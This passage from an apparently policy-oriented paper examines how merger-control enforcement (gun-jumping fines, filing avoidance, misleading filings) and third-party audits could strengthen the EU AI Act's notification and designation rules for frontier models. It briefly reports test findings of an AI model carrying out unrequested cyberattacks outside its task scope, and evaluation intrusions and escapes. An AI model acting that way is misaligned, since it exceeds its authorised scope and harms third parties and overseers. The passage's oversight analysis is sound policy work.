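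The Court of Justice also confirmed that the Commission could fine Altice twice, once for failing to notify and once for closing early. That helps the Commission if it wants to fine an AI provider separately for failing to notify and for neglecting safety work. But the ruling does not settle the question, because the Merger Regulation lists Altice's two breaches separately, while Article 101 of the AI Act does not list notification and safety failures separately.

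American penalties for gun-jumping are much smaller. The record is $5.6 million, which three oil producers agreed to pay in January 2025. Verdun had agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion in 2021. According to the complaint described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty for Violating Antitrust Pre-Transaction Notification*, EP let Verdun and its sister company XCL take control of much of EP's daily business during the waiting period, and they halted EP's planned drilling while oil was scarce. The penalty was 0.4% of the deal price. The previous gun-jumping settlement, a few months earlier, was for $3.5 million (Gibson Dunn, 2025).

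### Splitting a deal to avoid filing

In 2016 Toshiba needed money quickly and sold its medical business to Canon in two steps. A temporary buyer paid €800 for 95% of the shares. Canon paid €5.28 billion for the other 5% and for options to buy the rest. It used the options once regulators had cleared the deal. The European Commission treated both steps as one purchase that Canon had begun too early, and fined it €28 million in 2019. The General Court upheld the fine in 2022. In the United States, Canon and Toshiba each paid half of a $5 million penalty, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026).

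The medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences settled a similar case in July 2026. It bought JC Medical for $115 million, below the American filing threshold of $119.5 million at the time, and invested another $25 million in the seller. The authorities argued that the investment was part of the price, which brought the total to as much as $140 million. Mondaq's *FTC Secures Record USD12 Million Penalty For HSR Avoidance* quotes an email in which Edwards described the deal as "below the threshold! Intentional[.]"

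Edwards and the seller agreed to pay $12 million, the largest US payment for failing to file. That was about 16% of the maximum penalty for two firms in violation for 721 days. MedTech Dive reports that Edwards maintains it complied with the law.

American merger rules disregard any arrangement made to avoid filing and apply to the substance of the deal. The AI Act would benefit from an equivalent. A developer could divide training between two subsidiaries, and the rule for counting the two parts together appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

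### Misleading filings

When Facebook sought clearance to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this at the time. It fined Facebook €110 million in 2017. Facebook acknowledged the breach and does not appear to have appealed.

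The fine did not affect the clearance, because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. The Merger Regulation, however, lets the Commission revoke a clearance based on incorrect information from one of the firms.

The largest American penalty for a merger filing violation also involved omissions. In August 2026 the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million. The Justice Department alleged that KKR had altered documents in its filings for eight deals, omitted required documents for ten and filed nothing for two, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). Claims Journal's *KKR to Pay $250 Million to Resolve DOJ Merger Filing Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the department first sought $650 million. KKR disputes the allegations and said it settled to avoid the distraction of a lawsuit.

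HSR filings must include some documents that a firm wrote for its own use, such as papers on how a deal would affect competition. The evidence against KKR included emails telling staff to revise documents "for HSR purposes", according to National Law Review's *KKR Agrees to Historic $250 Million Penalty for Alleged Violations of HSR*. The Commission could similarly ask an AI provider for the internal forecast that its managers used to approve the training run. That forecast is harder to manipulate because those managers needed an accurate figure to buy the right number of chips.

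### Important deals below the thresholds

Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a young company. Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, but WhatsApp's turnover was too low to meet the EU thresholds. The Commission reviewed the deal only because Facebook asked it to, under a rule that allows such requests when at least three member states could review a deal themselves.

The Commission tried to close this gap with Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer deals below the EU thresholds to it. In 2021 it accepted a referral of the American company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which was developing blood tests for cancer and had no sales in Europe. None of the referring states could have reviewed the deal under their own law. Illumina closed the deal while the Commission was investigating. The Commission later prohibited the deal and fined Illumina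 €432 million, about 10% of its turnover.

In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept merger referrals from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. Illumina had already separated from Grail by then, after American regulators also opposed the deal.

Several member states now give their authorities "call-in" powers to review deals below the national thresholds. Italy's authority can require a notification up to six months after a deal closes if it sees a risk to competition. In 2024 it used this power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for managing AI chips, and referred the deal to the Commission, which cleared it. Firms dislike these powers because they can no longer tell from their accounts whether a deal needs review.

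The Digital Markets Act takes a milder approach. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about any planned purchase of a digital business, even if it falls below every merger-filing threshold, but this notice does not itself require them to wait before closing the deal.

The AI Act explicitly lets the Commission designate AI models below the compute threshold, which resembles a call-in power in merger control. Fining a developer for failing to notify such a model would be legally riskier, because the fine would depend on the disputed reading of Article 52 under which high capability alone requires notification. Illumina's case shows that even a very large fine is invalid if the authority had no jurisdiction.

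### Why firms usually file

Most firms can tell from their accounts or the purchase price whether they meet the thresholds. In the EU, they also normally discuss a draft filing with the Commission before formally submitting it, which settles many doubts about what to include.

Large deals are also hard to hide, because buyers, sellers, banks and shareholders all know about them. But Edwards did not announce its purchase of JC Medical at the time. The next day it agreed to buy JC Medical's only competitor in the field, which did not know about the first deal, according to Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement For HSR Act Violations*. The missing filing came to light only when the authorities investigated the second deal, Squire Patton Boggs notes. A training run is even easier to hide, since it needs no seller or change of ownership.

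Closing a deal before clearance can also cost the firms far more than the fine. Under the EU rules, the legal validity of most deals depends on clearance, and the Commission can order firms to undo a prohibited merger. Banks and sellers therefore insist on seeing the clearance before completing the deal. Nobody has a similar reason to ask an AI developer for proof that it notified. Business customers might have one if the law let them build products only on models that had been through the notification process.

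### The merger rules applied to AI

The last column of this table is a hypothetical for comparison and not a published proposal.

| | EU merger control | US merger control | AI Act | AI rules on the merger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Turnover | Value of the deal, and sometimes the firms' size | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP |
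| Timing | Before closing | Before closing | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will | Before training, and again before release |
| Standstill | Until clearance or a missed deadline | Usually 30 days, longer if the agencies ask for more | None | 30 days before release, with one possible extension |
| Maximum fine for silence | 10% of turnover | $53,088 a day | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of turnover |
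| Maximum fine for false information | 1% of turnover | $53,088 a day | As for silence if the information answers a formal request; unclear for a notification | 10% of turnover |

The hypothetical rules require two filings because an AI notification comes so early. The firm in the 16,000-chip example has to notify by 16 March. If the Commission had 25 working days from then, its deadline would fall in late April, about two weeks before training ends, and it would have to decide whether to clear a model that nobody could test yet. The second filing would contain the results of tests on the finished model.

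For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, a cap of 10% of turnover allows a fine of €200 million, compared with €60 million under the AI Act. If the firm saves €10 million by not notifying, the expected fine at the higher maximum exceeds that saving once the chance of being fined is above 5%. At the lower maximum, the chance must be above about 17%. But actual fines are often far below the cap. Altice paid well under 1% of its turnover, and even a 1% fine would be only €20 million for this firm.

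The American penalty, which accrues daily, would be lower still. The maximum would be about $10.6 million if the firm missed its 16 March deadline and the regulator found out 199 days later, on 1 October. But a daily penalty gives a firm that is already late a reason to file sooner.

The EU's 1% cap on fines for false information in merger filings would be too low for AI models. If a firm needs clearance to release its model, filing a false test report can have the same result as not filing, so the maximum fine should be the same for both.

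### A standstill before release

Several proposals would go further than the AI Act by requiring permission or testing before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them. The same year, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023) uses the approval of new drugs as its model. Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A merger-style standstill is lighter than a licence, because the firm can go ahead when the waiting period ends unless the regulator objects.

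Time to check a model before release matters most when the developer intends to publish it for download. A regulator can order a firm to sell a company it has bought, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. Thirty days would let the AI Office repeat the most important tests and ask about anything the developer had left out.

The Merger Regulation also requires the Commission to publish the names of the firms in each notified deal. If the Commission did the same for AI models at the second filing, outsiders could use the entries to spot missing notifications, as they could with a promptly published list of systemic-risk models. But a standstill does nothing about a firm that has wrongly or dishonestly concluded that its model is below the threshold.

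The obvious drawback is delay. For a model that earns €300 million a year in the EU, a 30-day wait would mean about €25 million in lost sales, though the firm could avoid much of the loss by filing while it finishes its own tests. The longest wait under the EU merger timetable, 32 weeks without suspensions, could last until the firm had a better model ready. Europeans would also get useful models later than everyone else. For open models, the delay might achieve little, because someone in Paris can download weights released in California.

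Release is also harder to define than the closing of a merger. Developers often give a model to selected customers first, or test it under another name, and then update it many times. The rules would need to require a new filing for any large gain in capability, or a firm could file a weak version and add the important capabilities later. They would also need an exception for urgent safety fixes, because a firm might otherwise have to wait a month to correct a dangerous fault.

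The AI Office may not have the staff to decide in time. Competition authorities clear most deals quickly because the firms' market shares are too small to raise concern, and they investigate only a few in depth. There is rarely such an easy first check for a frontier model. The Office's safety team of about 38 people could face several releases in the same month, and would then have to examine them superficially or extend the wait. Under the EU merger rule, missing the deadline would count as clearance, which the developer could show its customers even though nobody had finished checking the model. The American rule would be safer because the end of the waiting period doesn't count as approval.

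A standstill that only bars release would let the developer keep using the model internally during the wait, including to help train its successor. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal evaluation. Extending the standstill to internal use would cover that risk, but the developer could then hardly run the tests that the regulator needs to see.

On balance, a general standstill would overburden the AI Office at its present size. A 30-day wait limited to upper-tier models that developers plan to publish for download is easier to justify, because it would apply to fewer releases, and only to ones that nobody can reverse.

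## Assessment by third parties instead of, or on top of, self-assessment

A waiting period before release helps only if someone uses it to check the developer's work, and the AI Office's safety team is too small to check every model. Third-party assessment, meaning testing or auditing by a body other than the developer, could cover part of this work. The third party could check the compute figure, test what the model can do, or audit whether the developer followed its own procedure.

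### Checking the compute figure

An assessor checking a training compute total needs the cluster's scheduling records, the chip specifications, the dated forecast made before the run, and records of which generated text went into training, but not the model itself. An accounting or engineering firm could do the job if it employed a few people who can read cluster logs.

Sampling keeps the work cheap. Take the earlier firm whose two methods disagreed, and whose total passes 10^25 FLOP if 15% of the unexplained operations count as training. Suppose the firm says that all of them went on experiments, and an auditor picks 20 of those jobs at random, giving larger jobs a proportionally higher chance. The chance of picking only genuine experiments is:

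0.85^20 ≈ 0.04

The auditor would therefore pick at least one wrongly excluded job 96% of the time. If it recognised that the job had been wrongly excluded, it could then examine the rest.

The assessor still has to trust the developer to hand over complete records, because a sample of the log can't include a run on rented chips that the developer never logged. Financial auditors face the same problem with hidden bank accounts, and they ask a client's banks to confirm its balances directly. With the developer's permission, an AI auditor could ask cloud companies to confirm how many chip-hours they sold it. The AI Office cannot demand this information from cloud companies under Article 91.

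### Testing capabilities

Evaluators need extensive access to test a model's capabilities. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the code of practice commits signatories to giving evaluators what the test requires, including, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and its internal calculations. Evaluators also need past test results and enough computing power to repeat failed runs.

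The code suggests at least 20 business days (four weeks) for most tests, twice the period Article 52 allows for notification. A developer that orders an outside test when it first wonders whether its model matches the frontier will get the answer too late. It would have to book the assessor well before training ends.

Few bodies can do this work. The best known are METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Assessing a model under the AI Act involves judging whether it matches the most advanced ones, but a developer usually knows its rivals' models only through published scores. A tester that has worked with several developers and run the same tasks with the same tools on every leading model could say where a new one ranks without revealing anyone's results.

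The developer still decides which version to hand over and what training will follow. If a model goes to the testers in June and gets two more months of reinforcement learning before release, the June result may be too low. The testers could repeat a few tasks on the released version to find out.

### Auditing the procedure

A procedural auditor checks whether the firm did what it said it would do. The auditor needs the unredacted safety framework, meeting minutes, test logs and staff interviews. For designation, the auditor could usefully check whether the firm recalculated its compute each time it extended a training run, and whether it chose its comparison models before seeing the scores. Accounting firms do similar work in other industries and would need less AI expertise than a tester.

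Outside auditors would also find some of the structure already in place at firms that signed the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The assurance staff are the obvious people for an auditor to see first.

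The firm still decides what the procedure contains. If its written method leaves synthetic data out of the compute total, an auditor could truthfully report that the firm fully complied with the method, even though the method gives the wrong answer.

### External evaluation under the code of practice

The AI Act requires upper-tier providers to evaluate their models but not to use external evaluators. Signatories to the code must test each systemic risk themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomes this requirement, arguing that outsiders bring a broader range of expertise and make people trust the results more. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* also counts it as a strength but warns of potential loopholes.

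One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher, apart from a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question, and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. If the reference scores 80 on a general test and 60 on a cyberattack test, a new model that scores 80 and 58 could skip the external cyber evaluation, but one that scores 80 and 66 could not.

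The provider runs those benchmarks itself, so its own results determine whether an outsider checks its assessment. The new model's 58 could be the result of a hurried test. The code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors, which limits the problem for an honest provider. The exception should also matter less at the frontier, where a new model normally scores higher than the old one.

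A provider may also go without external evaluators if it searched early and found no qualified ones. A public call open for 20 business days is the code's example of a sufficient search. The provider itself still decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account.

For designation, the main limit of the code's requirement is that it applies only to models already in the upper tier. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal based on forecasts, the upper-tier duties end, including the external evaluation that might have shown the forecasts to be wrong. The Commission could avoid this by making an external test of the finished model a condition of acceptance.

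### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release if the developer agrees to give it access. The institute chooses its own tests, and the British taxpayer pays for the testing. In 2025 the code's chairs praised the institute's success in hiring people from the leading companies, but observed that it has no law on frontier models to enforce.

Its work on GPT-6 Astra shows the value of good access. According to The Next Web in September 2026, the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers outside the scope of its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester using the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests, would probably have seen far fewer of these attacks. The findings came out on 28 September, 25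 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

The European Commission can do more in its own evaluations because it can compel access. Under its July 2026 implementing regulation, it recruits experts through an open call and can keep a standing list of them. A provider may object that an expert isn't independent, but it cannot choose a replacement.

### Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest in making outside audits compulsory. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making it the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither of the other two requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

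The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

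The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

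DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the section on safety frameworks. That section also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so an auditor might reasonably ask for the compute figure of a model the firm had treated as below 10^26. This could expose an omission by a firm that accepts it is covered, but not by one that has wrongly concluded it isn't, because that firm will not hire an auditor.

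California regulates the assessors without requiring anyone to use them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which was enacted on 9 September 2026. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. California also uses the term "designated", but applies it to the assessor rather than the model. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in its press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

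Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong incentive to have their models certified. One would have given the developer of a certified model a complete defence against lawsuits over harm the model caused, and a later one would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant in court but not conclusive. This gives developers less reason to buy an audit, but it also removes the temptation to look for a lenient certifier.

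A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version described a public list and conflict-of-interest rules, intended to be ready if the state ever made audits compulsory. Illinois developers could benefit sooner, because their first audits are due on the same day as California's criteria.

### The accord and the pledges

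In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable. AP described it as an agreement to "self-police", which suggests that each firm will pick and pay its own auditor.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, ANI reported. Embedded evaluators might see a training run while it was happening, so they could be better placed than any other outsider to notice a missing notification. Whether they could tell a regulator depends on their contracts, which the firms will largely write.

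| Arrangement | Binding? | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the EU code | Only as a commitment by signatories | The provider | The provider |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | The developer decides whether to give access | The British government |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty to have an audit | The developer | The developer, at market rates |
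| White House accord | No | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | Not settled by the pledge |

No finding under these arrangements can by itself put a model into a regulated class. In the American states, only compute and revenue can put a model there. In the EU, the Commission could use an outside result as evidence for designating a model, and the scientific panel could cite one in a qualified alert.

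However, an assessor's finding can start the notification period. If an assessor tells a provider on 1 June that its training compute totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider can hardly deny that the condition has "become known". It would have to notify by 15 June at the latest.

### Why it matters who pays

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and the factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system with 473 factories.

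For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people.

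The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment rule achieved alone. It does suggest an important gap in Illinois's safeguards, because a ban on result-based fees does not help much if the auditor knows that the developer will decide next year whether to rehire it. An evaluator with five clients that pay equal amounts risks a fifth of its income by upsetting one of them.

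Some existing rules reduce auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them. Platforms also pay their own auditors under the Digital Services Act, but they cannot keep the same one for more than ten years in a row. Organisations designated under SB 813 will have to report changes in their funding that bear on their independence. The Commission's system for its own evaluations comes closest to the Gujarat reform, because the provider neither selects the expert nor controls future work. Illinois could go further by charging developers a levy and assigning auditors from a list, but it would have to amend the law.

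The Gujarat reform would transfer best to compute checks. A second inspector can repeat a count of chip-hours, just as the researchers' staff repeated the pollution readings, and a regulator can reward auditors whose counts were right. This would be harder for capability tests, because there is no agreed true value to compare an auditor's result with. Randomly assigning auditors would also help less, because a handful of evaluators would keep meeting the same ten or so developers.

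### Objections and replies

The shortage of evaluators is real, and the code's exception for failed searches concedes it. A rough calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and every model needs outside tests for the code's four specified risks (weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation). If each test takes four people 20 working days, the total is:

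10 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 9,600 person-days

At 220 working days a year, that is about 44 full-time specialists. This is more than the AI Office's whole safety team, but that many people could be trained. Three years of directly relevant work can be enough to meet the code's indicative qualifications for evaluation teams.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes the industry group TechNet as objecting that Illinois would make private auditing firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work. Legislators still moved the start from 2027 to 2028. Both sides have a point, because accounting firms can check whether a company followed its procedure, but few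 could judge whether its biology tests were any good.

The immaturity of assessment methods is a better reason to limit what an outside assessment decides than to go without it. The code's preamble calls finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge". Two teams may well get different results for the same model, and that disagreement is useful to a regulator, who would otherwise see only the developer's figure and might take it as settled. But it would be unwise to let a single outside score automatically decide whether a model belongs in the upper tier.

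Secrecy is easier to manage than access to the findings. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on the premises. Under the code, evaluators agree to protect commercial secrets, and the provider may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency agency have a right only to the redacted report, and the developer makes the redactions, as it does under SB 53.

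Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions in July 2026, which it attributed to misconfigured evaluations, and a fourth in September. The models were supposed to attack only practice targets. Adding testers creates more chances to set up a test wrongly, and a small evaluator may have weaker containment than the developer.

But the developers' internal tests carry the same danger, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so keeping outsiders away would not remove it. Regulators could require an independent check of the test environment before any dangerous run and make the tester report escapes. Fully simulated targets, like those the UK institute used for Astra, are safer than a connection to the internet. The response to these incidents also revealed a weakness in voluntary access. Anthropic announced in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment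 and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. This was a sensible precaution, but it stopped outside scrutiny just when the public had most reason to want it.

### Choosing an assessor

When a model is clearly above the compute threshold, an outside check of its total compute adds almost nothing to designation. The money is better spent on testing the model's risks, unless the provider files a rebuttal. In that case, an independent comparison with the leading models would help the Commission most.

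In a borderline case, a compute audit is the best use of assessors' time. Two people could spend two weeks on it, or 20 person-days, a quarter of the 80 in the capability test above, and could resolve whether reported compute of 9.7 × 10^24 was really 1.2 × 10^25. The regulator should choose the auditor, because a firm gains most from a favorable count when it is near the threshold.

A capable model below the compute threshold needs the expensive kind of assessor, but its developer doesn't have to hire one. The code does not apply to such a model unless it is already in the upper tier, and an audit of the firm's procedure would miss the model's capability if the procedure covered only compute. A government institute that has already tested the leading models could compare the model with them at the lowest extra cost.

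| Case | Assessor that adds most for its cost | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute clearly above the threshold | None for classification; a capability tester if the provider files a rebuttal | Whether the model's risks are acceptable |
| Compute close to the threshold | A compute auditor chosen by the regulator | Whether the records are complete |
| Capable model below the threshold | A government institute, or experts appointed by the Commission | How close to the leading models counts as a match |
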